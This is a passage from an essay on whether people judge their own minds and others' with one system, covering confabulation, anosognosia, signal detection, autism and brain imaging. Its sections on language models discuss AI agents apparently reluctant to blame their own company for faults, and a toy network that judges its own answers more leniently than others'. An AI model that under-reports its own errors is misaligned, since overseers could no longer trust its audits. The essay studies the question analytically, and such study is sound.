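His evidence that people have this second method comes from confabulation. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and a confederate moved one computer mouse together while the participant heard words through headphones. On some trials the confederate secretly stopped the cursor on a picture of an object the participant had just heard named. Participants tended to say that they had intended the stop. They claimed this more strongly the shorter the interval between the word and the stop, and did not claim it when the word came a second after the stop. A bystander who knew what the participant had heard might have reasoned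 in the same way. The participants were wrong only because the experimenters had made the most reasonable explanation false, and in ordinary life it would usually be true.

So a person with a broken monitor could still attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to herself fairly accurately. She would make more mistakes than other people, but we would rarely notice, because we normally defer to what people say about their own minds. Some of her false reports would even become true, as when she reports an intention she doesn't have and then forms it because she reported it.

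She may also not notice the change. Roche cites patients whose surgeons had cut the main connections between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. If an experimenter shows an instruction to leave the room only to the right half, the patient may get up. The left half, which controls speech, has not received the instruction, and the patient says something like "I was thirsty and wanted a drink." The researchers sometimes reminded a patient that the operation could have this effect. He would agree, then go back to inventing reasons in the next series of trials.

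This undermines an argument on each side. Nichols and Stich cite patients with schizophrenia who feel that someone else controls their actions or puts thoughts into their heads. Roche replies that interpretation should largely hide the damage, so the symptoms should be far less conspicuous than these. On the other side, Mark Engelbert and Carruthers had argued that if people detected their beliefs and desires through separate mechanisms or channels, some patients should be able to report their beliefs but not their desires, and there seem to be none. But the lack of such reports proves little if patients with this damage can work out their desires by interpretation.

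Roche's argument concerns mental states, but it also raises a difficulty about the denial of paralysis. A patient whose self-monitoring is impaired but whose ability to interpret is intact should be able to look at her motionless arm, judge it as she judges someone else's, and conclude that she cannot move it. The self-monitoring account therefore also needs a further explanation of why denial persists.

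The most promising one is that the damaged monitor still produces a signal, but a wrong one. A driver whose fuel gauge is dead will estimate the fuel from the miles she has driven, but a driver whose gauge is stuck at "full" has no reason to. Similarly, if a damaged monitor kept signalling that the arm had moved, the patient might never turn to interpretation. On this version, the self-monitoring account predicts denial, but only for some kinds of damage.

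### Inferring separate systems from a dissociation

Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, describes neuropsychologists' argument from such patients to separate systems as an inference to the best explanation, not a deduction. Researchers ask which theory of the normal mind best accounts for a pattern of damage, so the conclusion is weaker if other explanations also fit the pattern well.

His examples come from memory research. After an operation, a patient known as HM could repeat a short string of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Psychologists then thought that everything reached long-term memory through the short-term store, and HM fitted that theory because he might have lost only the later stage. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally, which should have been impossible on that theory. HM and KF form a double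 dissociation, in which each patient can do what the other cannot, and their cases shifted opinion towards a theory with two routes into long-term memory.

A patient who judges others correctly and herself wrongly shows only a one-way dissociation. The psychologist Tim Shallice warned that such a result may be a resource artefact, in which damage to a single system impairs the more demanding task first. For example, a patient who can read common words but not rare ones doesn't show that separate systems read the two kinds, because rare words are harder. Judging oneself may likewise be harder than judging others, especially for someone who has to try to move an arm and watch for the result at the same time.

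Finding a patient with the opposite pattern would help, but not every such pair rules out a single system. Suppose Anna answers 90 per cent of questions about other people correctly and 70 per cent of questions about herself, while Beth scores 20 per cent on others and 40 per cent on herself. Anna judges others better than herself and Beth does the reverse, yet damage to one system could produce both results. Accuracy about others might survive mild damage and collapse under severe damage, while accuracy about oneself declines steadily. Anna would then have the mild damage and Beth the severe.

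One system of this kind cannot explain two patients whose scores cross over, with Anna better than Beth at judging others and Beth better than Anna at judging herself. More damage to the system cannot improve performance on either task, so neither woman's system could be more damaged than the other's. According to Davies, this crossing matters more than whether each patient scores within the normal range on her better task.

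Even a crossing pattern leaves other explanations open. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines that we know nothing of anatomy and meet one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the reverse allergy. We might infer that separate systems digest prawns and peanuts, when one system digests both and only some chemical details differ. Self-judgment and other-judgment could overlap almost as completely, and one could still fail without the other because a small component serves only one of them, such as whatever supplies feeling from one's own limbs. A crossing pattern would be good evidence that some component differs, but poor evidence about how much the two judgments share.

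Chater adds that a dissociation can arise even when both tasks use all the same components, if only one task has a back-up for the damaged component. Someone who injures her right hand can pick fruit with her left but cannot write legibly on a blackboard with it, while someone who injures her legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit. If Roche is right that interpretation can stand in for a broken monitor, self-judgment has a back-up, and whether patients show a deficit depends partly on whether they use it.

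Chance can also produce dissociations. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2022) built an artificial neural network with a single mechanism and obtained apparent double dissociations from it. They explain these results as the extremes of ordinary variation in how well such a network performs. Studies of single patients have conventionally required a score below the normal range on one task and within it on the other, but two nearly equal scores can meet that standard if they fall on either side of the boundary. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* used simulations to show that the conventional standard often finds a dissociation in people who have none. The error rate among these people was low when the criteria also required the difference between the two scores to be unusual compared with the differences among healthy people. For a patient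 with anosognosia, this means comparing the gap between her two kinds of judgment with the gap healthy people show on the same questions.

### Equal sensitivity, different caution

A gap can appear without damage or a second system if a person needs stronger evidence to find fault with herself than with others. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, measures separately how well someone can tell errors from correct answers and how readily she calls something an error.

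Suppose that each answer gives a judge an impression of wrongness, which we can express as a number. Correct answers give impressions that vary around −0.75, and wrong answers give impressions that vary around +0.75, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). Here d′ is 1.5. Her threshold, *c*, is the value above which she calls an answer wrong. If Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

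- the proportion of errors she detects is Φ(0.75 − *c*);
- the proportion of correct answers she wrongly calls errors, her false alarms, is Φ(−0.75 − *c*).

She sets her threshold at 0 for other people's answers and at 1 for her own. In other people's answers she detects Φ(0.75), or 77 per cent, of the errors and wrongly flags 23 per cent of the correct answers. In her own she detects Φ(−0.25), or 40 per cent, of the errors and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the correct answers. An experimenter who showed her only errors would find a gap of 37 percentage points and might call it a blind spot, although she can tell errors from correct answers equally well in both cases.

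To find out, the experimenter has to include correct answers. Converting each rate back to its position on the bell curve and subtracting gives a d′ of 1.5 both for other people's answers (0.75 − (−0.75)) and for her own (−0.25 − (−1.75)). If her false alarms about herself had stayed at 23 per cent while detection fell to 40 per cent, d′ for her own answers would be only 0.5, and she would really be worse at recognising her own errors. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate is not enough, because that difference is 55 points for other people's answers and 36 for her own, even though d′ is the same.

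The higher threshold produces more correct judgements overall whenever fewer than about a third of the answers are wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong, she judges 90 per cent of her own answers correctly and 77 per cent of other people's. If half are wrong, she still judges 77 per cent of other people's correctly but only 68 per cent of her own. A judge who is usually right may therefore do well to doubt herself less, though she will miss more of her own errors.

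With patients, a working limb is the equivalent of a correct answer. A researcher who asks a patient only about paralysed arms cannot tell whether she is cautious about calling an arm paralysed or unable to recognise paralysis. The researcher also needs the patient's judgments of her own good arm and of healthy people's arms.

### Errors that come from ignorance

People also miss their own errors because whatever caused the error keeps them from seeing it. Suppose A and B each know the answers to 80 of 100 questions, and which ones A knows is independent of which ones B knows. Each gives the right answer when she knows it and a wrong one otherwise, and each recognises an error only if she knows the answer.

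A gets 20 questions wrong. She doesn't know the answers, so she catches none of these errors. B also gets 20 wrong. On average, A knows the correct answers to 80 per cent of those questions, so she catches 16 of B's errors. By the same reasoning, B catches 16 of A's. The third-person advantage in catching errors is 80 percentage points, even though A applies the same knowledge in the same way to every answer.

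The size of the gap depends on how much A and B differ in what they don't know. If they had learned from the same incomplete textbook and knew the same 80 answers, A would catch none of B's errors either, and the gap would disappear. If A knew half of the answers that B got wrong, she would catch 10 of B's 20 errors. An experiment that compares how well someone marks her own work and a stranger's therefore partly measures how different their education was.

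Crediting the identical item to someone else removes this problem. Suppose A sees her own 20 wrong answers again and is told that B wrote them. She still knows none of the right answers, so she catches no errors under either name and the gap is zero. Any gap that remains when the wording is identical must come from something other than her knowledge of the question. But A would catch nothing in this test whatever she thought of herself, so the experimenter needs errors she can correct. That is why Tsui planted errors of that kind.

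Crediting the same answer to someone else does not remove the problem of caution, because the name may change how much evidence the judge wants before she objects. In the earlier example, the detection rate for the same wrong answers would still be 77 per cent under B's name and 40 per cent under A's. The experimenter therefore also has to credit correct answers to both people and compare d′.

### A gap that vanished

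A comparison can also go wrong because "own" and "other" differ in an unintended way. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) reports a large example from a simulated supply chain. Six AI agents each handled one step, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods in a shop. Arslan inserted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. An agent that noticed a problem could name the step where it thought the problem began. In some versions one company ran the whole chain, and in others the steps were split among three or six companies.

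Agents traced faults much less accurately when the fault had begun in their own company:

| Model and number of companies | Fault began in own company | Fault began in another company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, three | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, six | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, six | 18.5% | 63.8% |

The apparent reluctance to blame one's own side in these figures disappeared when Arslan compared agents at the same distance from the defect. When each company runs one step, "own company" means the agent at the step where the defect entered. That agent sees the defect in the material it receives and naturally blames an earlier step.

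The most telling check was the version with a single company, where there was no other company to blame. Even there, the accuracy of agents one step after the defect ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 per cent, depending only on where in the chain the defect had entered. Dividing the chain among three companies barely changed accuracy at matching positions, which went from 97.7 to 97.6 per cent, from 16.4 to 17.3 and from 5.4 to 1.6. GPT-4.1 Mini also blamed the first step in 95 per cent of the cases it flagged as a missing record, so its accuracy on those cases depended heavily on whether the first step was at fault.

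Arslan's study shows that position alone can produce a gap of 17 to 45 percentage points that looks like bias in one's own favour. Tsui's comparison changes an error's label and position together, so position may help explain its result too. Arslan's study does not show that language models judge their own errors as well as other people's, because its agents were tracing the origin of faults they had not made.

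## Whether the two kinds of judgment share one system

How much we can learn from a third-person advantage depends on whether people judge themselves and others with one system, as Carruthers holds, or with two, as Nichols and Stich hold. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), including Carruthers, point out in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* that two separate systems could still share concepts such as belief. The two-systems view does require that damage or distraction can disrupt either system and spare the other.

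### The psychiatric cases

Nichols and Stich predict a double dissociation. They expect some people to understand other minds but not their own, and others the reverse. For the first group, they point to the passivity symptoms of schizophrenia already mentioned, in which people feel that someone else controls their actions or thoughts. For the second, they point to autism, which usually involves difficulty with mindreading. According to Rimkevičius, they also drew on paranoid schizophrenia and on alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings.

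Carruthers replies that schizophrenia and autism impair both abilities, and that it remains highly controversial whether either condition can impair one without the other. He traces passivity symptoms to a failure in the mechanism that checks a movement against its expected results. The movement then feels foreign, and a sound mindreading system draws the wrong conclusion. He also places the cause of alexithymia outside mindreading. Healthy people simply recognise whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and he thinks a fault in that recognition causes the condition.

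Carruthers can give this kind of reply whenever a patient misjudges only herself, because on his theory some of the evidence concerns only oneself and may be faulty. He cannot give it when someone judges others poorly but herself normally, because if mindreading is the only way to know one's own thoughts, a person who has lost it cannot know them, however good her evidence. That pattern would therefore be a much more serious problem for the ISA theory, and autism is the obvious condition in which to look for it.

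The evidence on schizophrenia is incomplete. Hohendorf and Bauer (2023), in *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, reviewed 20 experiments on how closely people's confidence follows their accuracy. People with symptoms of psychosis did worse than healthy people, by a medium-sized margin. This fits both views, since both expect some patients with schizophrenia to judge themselves badly. To separate the two views, researchers would need to know whether the same patients could judge other people's minds.

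### Autism and confidence

Nicholson and colleagues tested the prediction about autism by measuring metacognition, which here means judging one's own mental performance. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw two patches and picked the one with more pixels or the lighter blue. The question "Are you confident?" then appeared. Participants won points if their choice had been right and lost points if it had been wrong, with 30 points at stake if they answered yes and 10 if they answered no.

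The researchers scored each person's confidence judgments by the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. Here d′, the measure of sensitivity described earlier, shows how well she told the patches apart. Meta-d′ shows, on the same scale, how well her yes and no answers separated her right choices from her wrong ones. A low ratio means that she knows less about her own accuracy than one would expect from her choices.

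The first experiment compared 25 autistic children and adolescents, aged about 13 on average, with 25 others of similar age and IQ. The two groups were about equally good at telling the patches apart (a d′ of 1.00 and 1.02), but the average confidence ratio was 0.51 in the autistic group and 1.45 in the comparison group. The autistic participants were also worse at describing what animated triangles in short films were thinking or intending, scoring 46 per cent against 70 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly on a test of reading expressions from photographs of eyes.

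Nicholson and colleagues also ran a version that did not ask about confidence. Participants chose between two shapes, one of which carried higher stakes. Autistic participants did no worse on this version. The researchers suggest that an easy choice feels good and makes people bolder, so they can bet sensibly without thinking about their own minds. If so, someone can respond well to her own uncertainty without judging herself to be uncertain, and only the judgment would need mindreading.

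Autism might still impair two separate systems at once. To rule this out, the researchers gave people without autism a second task that used their mindreading. In the second experiment, 160 students did either the confidence task or the betting task, and half of them also listened to short phrases and named the feeling the speaker conveyed while they did it. Naming feelings made confidence less accurate but had no significant effect on betting. In the third experiment, two new groups of 31 people did the confidence task while judging whether the speaker was male or female. One group heard the original phrases, and the other heard sentences spoken in a flat voice with the words in reverse order, which should leave little emotion to detect.

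| What participants did besides the confidence task | d′ | Meta-d′ | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Named the speaker's feeling | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Named the speaker's sex, original phrases | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Named the speaker's sex, reversed words | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

The researchers concluded that only the mindreading task interferes with self-judgment, because the ratio fell significantly only in that condition, but the table gives reason to doubt this. Meta-d′ fell by only about a third in that condition, although the average ratio of 0.02 suggests that people had lost all insight into their accuracy. Ratios become extreme when someone's d′ is close to zero, and in this condition their standard deviation was almost 4. Measured by meta-d′ alone, people who named the speaker's sex from the original phrases did no better than people who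 named the feeling.

Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that listeners might pick up the speaker's emotion automatically from the original phrases, which could explain the similar figures. They add that naming feelings may be harder because the possible answers changed on every trial. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for a shared system than the ratios make it appear.

### Later and conflicting results on autism

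Other studies of autism conflict with this one, and several come from overlapping groups of researchers, so the disagreement is not simply between supporters and opponents of Carruthers. Grainger, Williams and Lind (2016), in *Judgment of Learning Accuracy in High-functioning Adolescents and Adults*, found that autistic adolescents and adults judged whether they had learned pairs of words as accurately as the comparison groups did. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, had people bet on their own decisions. Among students, and in a general population sample, those with more autistic traits judged their accuracy less well. But adults diagnosed with autism judged theirs as well as others of the same age and IQ, although they took longer over the bets.

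Carpenter and Williams later combined the available studies. According to *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations*, they found that autistic children judged themselves modestly less accurately than other children, while autistic and non-autistic adults hardly differed. The effect also varied with the type of task and how researchers scored it.

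The result for adults is hard for the ISA theory to explain if autistic adults still have difficulty with mindreading. A defender might answer that they have learned another way of doing the tasks, which would fit the longer times in Carpenter's study. But a method that gives accurate self-judgments without mindreading would be an exception to the claim that mindreading is the only route. A better reply is that their remaining mindreading ability is enough for these simple tasks, especially with the extra evidence people have about themselves. That is possible, but it makes autism a weaker test than either side had hoped. The current data fit a partial overlap between the abilities better than the complete separation that Nichols and Stich predicted.

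### Overlap in the brain

Carruthers also predicts that judging oneself and judging others activate the same brain regions. He lists the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes; the posterior cingulate cortex, further back along the midline; and the temporal pole, temporo-parietal junction and superior temporal sulcus, towards the sides of the brain.

Vaccaro and Fleming (2018), in *Thinking about thinking*, combined 47 imaging studies in which a total of 2,215 participants judged their own decisions or memories. They found eight places in the brain where the studies reported activity more consistently than chance would produce. They then compared these places with the map for "mentalising" (another word for mindreading) from Neurosynth, a database that links words in published papers to the brain activity reported in them.

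The two maps overlapped in two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex but mostly differed elsewhere. Both included the precuneus, a region near the back of the midline, but they overlapped little there because the activity for self-judgment lay further back and higher up. The insula and the outer surface of the frontal lobes appeared only in the map for self-judgment. The temporo-parietal junction and the temporal pole, both on Carruthers's list, appeared only in the map for mindreading.

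Vaccaro and Fleming nevertheless suggest that the shared frontal regions may represent thoughts about thoughts, whether one's own or someone else's. The rest of the self-judgment network might supply lower-level feelings of uncertainty. Some parts of the system would then serve both kinds of judgment, and others only judgments about oneself.

Differences between their maps might reflect the subject matter, because the studies of self-judgment mostly concerned memory and simple decisions, whereas studies of mindreading often concern emotions and social intentions. Many of the self-judgment studies also looked for activity that rose or fell with confidence, but that activity might depend on the difficulty of the task or the time taken. Carruthers had made a similar complaint about earlier imaging studies, some of which compared remembering one's own mental state with inferring someone else's.

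Jiang, Wang and Wan (2022), in *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty*, came closer to a matched comparison. People judged how uncertain they were, had been in the past, or others were about the same kind of perceptual decision. Suzuki (2022), in *Inferences regarding oneself and others in the human brain*, summarises the result as showing that distinct regions of the medial prefrontal cortex are involved in judging oneself and judging others. This makes it harder to attribute the differences between the earlier maps to subject matter alone, and even the region where those maps overlapped may contain separate parts for the two kinds of judgment.

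Imaging shows where brain activity occurs, but not whether it is necessary. In *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition*, Kapetaniou, Moisa and colleagues (2025) therefore used a weak alternating current through the scalp to alter activity at the very front of the brain. The 39 people in their main analysis chose between a small sum now and a larger one later, then rated their confidence that they had made the best choice. Between these trials they did a false-belief task in which a cartoon figure, Jack, put a ball in one of two hats while another, Jill, was away. Participants said either where the ball was or where Jill would think it was.

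Stimulation at 5 cycles per second weakened the connection between people's confidence and how clear-cut their choices were, but had no detectable effect on the false-belief task. If one system makes both kinds of judgment, stimulating it should have disturbed both. However, the stimulated region might supply evidence about oneself to a common system, in which case disturbing it would affect only self-judgment.

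The effect on confidence is also fragile. The researchers had expected stimulation to improve self-judgment, as it had in their earlier work, but it made self-judgment worse. A weaker current did improve it in a second sample, and they suggest that the effect reverses at high intensity. The effects of stimulation at 5 and 10 cycles per second did not differ significantly.

Kapetaniou and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on metacognition scored lower on mindreading, which they count as evidence against a shared system. But their mindreading score was based on how much a false belief slowed people down, and a longer delay looks more like difficulty than skill. Unless they reversed the score, the correlation would point towards a shared system.

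### Anosognosia and other people's perspectives

The studies of confidence concern small errors of self-judgment. Anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which patients are unaware of their own paralysis, is a much larger error, and some evidence connects it to difficulty in understanding others. *Mentalizing the body* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, 2016) compared 15 patients with anosognosia after damage to the right half of the brain, 15 patients with similar strokes who knew about their paralysis, and 15 healthy people. Participants had to work out what a scene looks like from another position and, in verbal tasks, what another person would think.

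The patients with anosognosia did worse than both other groups when they had to take a third-person perspective instead of their own. Individually, most of them had difficulty with the other person's thoughts but not with that person's view of a scene. This difficulty tended to be greater in patients with more severe unawareness. It was associated with damage to areas including parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes that other studies have linked to mindreading. According to Beccherle and colleagues, these patients had particular trouble with questions about paralysis, above all their own.

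A single system for both kinds of judgment would explain why they are impaired together. But a stroke damages whatever tissue shares a blood supply, so it may impair two separate systems that lie close together. This is why neuropsychologists generally give less weight to cases where two abilities are lost together than to cases where one is lost and the other spared. The patients' difficulty with judging paralysis in particular also suggests a narrower deficit than a general loss of mindreading.

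A self-monitoring theorist could also accept the finding. That theory had to explain why interpretation does not make up for a broken monitor, and if the patient's stroke has also impaired her ability to take another person's point of view, she has lost part of that back-up. Besharati and colleagues claim only that such deficits may contribute to anosognosia.

The two women in the Ramachandrans' experiment said that the other person was moving his motionless arm well. This seems to be a more direct case for a shared system, since they made the same mistake about him as about themselves. But judging whether an arm is moving doesn't require attributing any thought to its owner. If the women had lost something that both judgments require, it may have been a way of perceiving movement. People may judge another person's movement partly by simulating it with the brain systems they use to move,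 so that damage to those systems distorts both judgments. That would be a shared component outside the mindreading system.

The women may simply have been inclined to say that anybody can move, and only their answers about people who were moving properly could rule that out. Three patients are also too few to show how often denial extends to others.

The third woman judged the other person correctly, as do some patients in other studies. This seems to conflict with Besharati's result, possibly because the tasks differ. Recognising that somebody's arm hangs still requires sight and the idea of paralysis, whereas Besharati's verbal tasks required patients to work out what somebody thinks, so a patient could manage one and fail the other. Marcel's question, in which the patient imagines the examiner in her state, is also about the examiner's performance rather than the examiner's thoughts.

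If judging one's own movement and judging someone else's share a component, patients who deny everyone's paralysis could have damage to that component, while patients who deny only their own could have faulty evidence about their own limbs. Anosognosia would then be at least two disorders, as many neurologists already suspect on other grounds. The shared component would still work in patients who judge other people's paralysis better than their own, so it could not be the cause of their failure to recognize their own.

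### A gap in language models

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, built a game to test whether language models can keep track of what they and others know. The model plays A, with B as its teammate, against C and D. It reads a short story in which the players put objects into containers, move them, and leave or enter a room. Under the rules, a player outside the room does not learn what happens inside. At the end, the model learns which player must name the contents of a certain container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model may ask another player for information or tell another player something, either of which deducts half a point, or it may pass with no deduction.

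The best move depends on who knows what. If the model must answer, it should pass when it saw the last change, and ask B when it left the room while others stayed. If B must answer, the model should tell B about any change that B missed, and pass if B already knows. Other stories test whether the model recognises that B's belief is still true although B has been away, and whether it refrains from helping an opponent. Each model played 26 types of story ten times each, with different objects. A model that always chose the same one of the two plausible moves would score 50 per cent.

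Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, from seven providers, and ten people recruited through online groups interested in AI alignment. Some models had to answer with their move alone, while others could first write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The most recent models matched people at tracking what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. The people did about equally well on all the tasks. With written reasoning, several recent models reached the human level on self-knowledge too.

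To find out what was missing, Ackerman gave models that had succeeded at least partly without written reasoning a list of what each player knew or believed instead of the story. The rules and available moves stayed the same. The table gives the average percentage of correct moves.

| What the model has to judge | Story | List of who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53.2 | 91.9 |
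| Whether its teammate knows the contents | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true | 64.3 | 97.4 |
| Whether the other player is a teammate or an opponent | 60.9 | 76.6 |

So the models could generally act on being told that they did not know something, but they did not work it out from the story. They had trouble with plain questions about the stories as well as with choosing a move. When Ackerman asked six models such questions, they were right about their teammate's knowledge 95.0 per cent of the time, about the content of its false beliefs 99.7 per cent of the time, and about their own knowledge 61.5 per cent of the time.

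Written reasoning seems to help partly because the models often restate the events and the players' knowledge before they decide, which supplies the missing list. Models that called themselves "I" in their reasoning tended to do better on self-knowledge than models that called themselves "you", but those that used "I" very often also tended to insist repeatedly that they knew the answer.

This is a clear third-person advantage, but the models had better evidence about others than about themselves. When B has missed something, the story usually describes the change, so the model has read both that B left and that the object moved. When the model's own character leaves, the story describes nothing that happens in the room afterwards, so the model has to infer that something might have changed. That is a harder inference, and a fairer comparison would include stories in which B leaves and the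 model isn't told what B missed. People found the self-knowledge stories no harder, but unlike the models without written reasoning, they could think before answering. Ackerman uses the human scores only to show that the stories are clear and the tasks possible.

Ackerman also reports that, without written reasoning, scores on self-knowledge were unrelated to scores on the other tasks, which were generally related to one another. This adds little evidence for a separate ability beyond the low self-knowledge scores, because when every model scores close to chance, the differences between them are mostly noise, and noise won't correlate with anything.

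### One set of weights, several computations

A language model could use different systems to judge itself and others, even though it has only one set of weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it turns input into output. The same weights can carry out different computations on different inputs.

A small example shows how. Suppose a network receives three numbers. The first, *x*, is the strength of the evidence that an answer is wrong, from 0 to 10. The second, *s*, is a general suspicion about whoever gave the answer, also from 0 to 10. The third, *r*, is a label: 0 if the answer is someone else's and 1 if it is the network's own. The network calculates

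score = max(0, *x* − 10*r*) + max(0, *s* − 10(1 − *r*)).

If the answer is someone else's, *r* is 0, so the second term is zero and the score equals *x*. If the answer is the network's own, the first term is zero and the score equals *s*. With strong evidence of an error (*x* = 8) and little suspicion (*s* = 1), the score is 8 for another's answer and 1 for its own. A rule that flags any score above 5 would catch the error only in the other's answer. The network uses the same weights in both cases, but it judges another's answer only by the evidence and its own only by the suspicion.

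Nobody has shown that chat models contain such a switch. The example shows only that shared weights do not rule one out, just as having one brain does not settle whether people have one system for knowing minds. A model may also use many of the same calculations to write about itself and about others, with a difference at a single step, as in Chater's example of the prawns and the peanuts.

Ackerman lengthened the stories in two ways, by adding irrelevant events and by adding changes in what the players knew or believed. For models without written reasoning, the irrelevant events made little consistent difference, but the added changes made the models that had succeeded less accurate about others. This suggests that these models were tracking what the players knew and believed, with a limited capacity for doing so. Models with written reasoning showed the same effect when they judged others,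 but not when they judged themselves. Ackerman takes this as suggestive evidence that they solve the self-knowledge task without tracking mental states as the story unfolds.

A stronger test would look inside the model. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from a model's internal activity, and Ackerman cites 2024 work by Zhu and colleagues in which probes identified belief states. But finding that a probe can read both "B does not know" and "I do not know" would not show whether the model uses either. Researchers would have to alter the internal state that stands for B's ignorance, check that the model's advice to B changes, and then see whether the same alteration affects how the model acts on its own ignorance.

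## Different evidence about oneself and about others

A single system that judged everybody by the same rules could still judge its owner less accurately than it judged other people if it received different evidence about her. A stroke patient judges another person's arm mainly by looking at it. She can look at her own arm too, but she also has her intention to move it, her expectation of how the movement will feel, and any remaining sensation. One influential account of anosognosia for hemiplegia holds that this extra evidence misleads her, because her brain plans a movement and she mistakes the plan for the movement. If this is right, it explains how a damaged self-monitor could keep indicating that her arm has moved when it hasn't.

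### From the intention to the sense of having moved

The account borrows a computational model of movement that Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. When someone decides to lift her arm, her brain sends commands to the muscles and uses a copy of the commands to predict what she will feel if the arm rises. A mechanism called the comparator checks this prediction against the sensations that follow. If they match, she goes on thinking she has lifted her arm. If they differ widely, the comparator produces an error signal, and she realises the movement has failed.

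In this model, people's awareness of their own movements comes mostly from the prediction. Healthy people constantly correct small deviations without noticing them, and notice a mismatch only when it exceeds a certain size. A little unawareness is therefore normal, and Jenkinson and Fotopoulou regard anosognosia as an extreme form of it.

Researchers disagree about where the process breaks down. Heilman and colleagues proposed that patients no longer form the intention to move. Without an intention there is no prediction, so a motionless arm produces no mismatch and the patient never discovers her paralysis. Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert proposed in 2000 that patients do form the intention and the prediction, but receive too little sensation to contradict the prediction, because the stroke has damaged the relevant brain areas or because they neglect that side. Berti and colleagues think the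 comparator itself is damaged.

A simple rule shows the differences. Suppose that a patient plans to lift her arm by *p* centimetres, her senses indicate a rise of *f* centimetres, and the comparator ignores gaps of up to 5 centimetres between the two. If the gap is within that limit, or if no comparison takes place, she believes that her arm rose by *p*. If the gap is larger, or if she planned no movement, she believes that it rose by *f*.

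| Situation | *p* | *f* | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person whose arm stops slightly short | 30 | 27 | The arm rose 30 cm |
| Paralysed patient who knows it | 30 | 0 | The arm did not move, though she tried |
| Heilman's version: no intention | none | 0 | The arm did not move, and nothing seems wrong |
| Frith's version: no sensation from the arm | 30 | none | The arm rose 30 cm |
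| Berti's version: damaged comparator | 30 | 0 | The arm rose 30 cm |
| Patient watching someone else's paralysed arm | none | 0 | The arm did not move |

In Frith's and Berti's versions, the patient uses the same rule to judge herself and the other person. She is wrong only about herself because she has a plan only for her own arm. Heilman's version does not explain why some patients insist that they have just moved, which Jenkinson and Fotopoulou consider a weakness.

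### Whether patients still intend to move

Some researchers have looked for signs of intention in the muscles. When a healthy person moves one arm, the chest muscles on both sides contract. In 1994 Gold, Heilman and colleagues asked a man with anosognosia to squeeze a device that measures grip. Both chest muscles contracted when he used his good hand, but neither did when he was supposed to use the other, which fits Heilman's version. Berti and colleagues question the diagnosis, because the man could squeeze with the affected hand. Two other patients gave the opposite result, though three patients are too few to settle the question. A 59-year-old woman showed muscle activity in her paralysed limb when she imagined or attempted movements, and a patient of Berti's tensed the left side of the neck when trying to reach with the left arm.

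Watching patients try to move has not settled the question either. In 1997 Adair and colleagues studied four people who were temporarily paralysed, and unaware of it, after a barbiturate injection given before epilepsy surgery. Three became more aware of the paralysis after trying to move, as Heilman would expect if they had lacked the intention to move. The fourth became aware only after also seeing the result. Another patient, a 27-year-old man who had denied his paralysis for more than a year after a head injury, strained hard to lift his left arm when the examiner asked. He seemed surprised that it did not move, and for a while he was more aware of his condition. He could evidently form the intention and notice the failure, but the knowledge did not last.

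Two later experiments are more informative. In 2009 Jenkinson and colleagues showed people pictures of a handle, half pink and half yellow, at various angles, and asked which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it. The participants then grasped the real handle. Because the two hands are mirror images, the researchers could use a patient's good hand to work out how the paralysed one would have grasped it. Eight patients with anosognosia and ten who knew about their paralysis both predicted the paralysed hand's grasp correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Both groups did somewhat worse than 22 healthy people, but the patients with anosognosia could plan a movement of the paralysed hand as well as the other patients could.

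In *'Moving' a paralysed hand* (2012), Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues asked blindfolded people to draw straight lines with the right hand while drawing circles with the left. Healthy people cannot keep the two movements apart, so their lines bulge into ovals. Three patients with anosognosia, who believed they were drawing with both hands, also drew ovals with the right hand although the left lay still. The effect was about as large as in ten healthy people who really moved both hands. It did not appear in five patients who knew they were paralysed, or in two patients with motor neglect, who can move the arm but fail to use it.

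These patients must have planned the circle, since the plan changed what the other hand drew. A patient who only made up a story about having moved would not have drawn an oval. But the comparator account fits the aware patients less well. If they had planned the circle and then noticed that the left hand had failed, their lines should have bulged too. Perhaps people stop planning movements they know to be impossible. In that case, the false belief might sustain the intention, whereas on the comparator account the intention produces the belief.

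### Whether the intention produces the false claim

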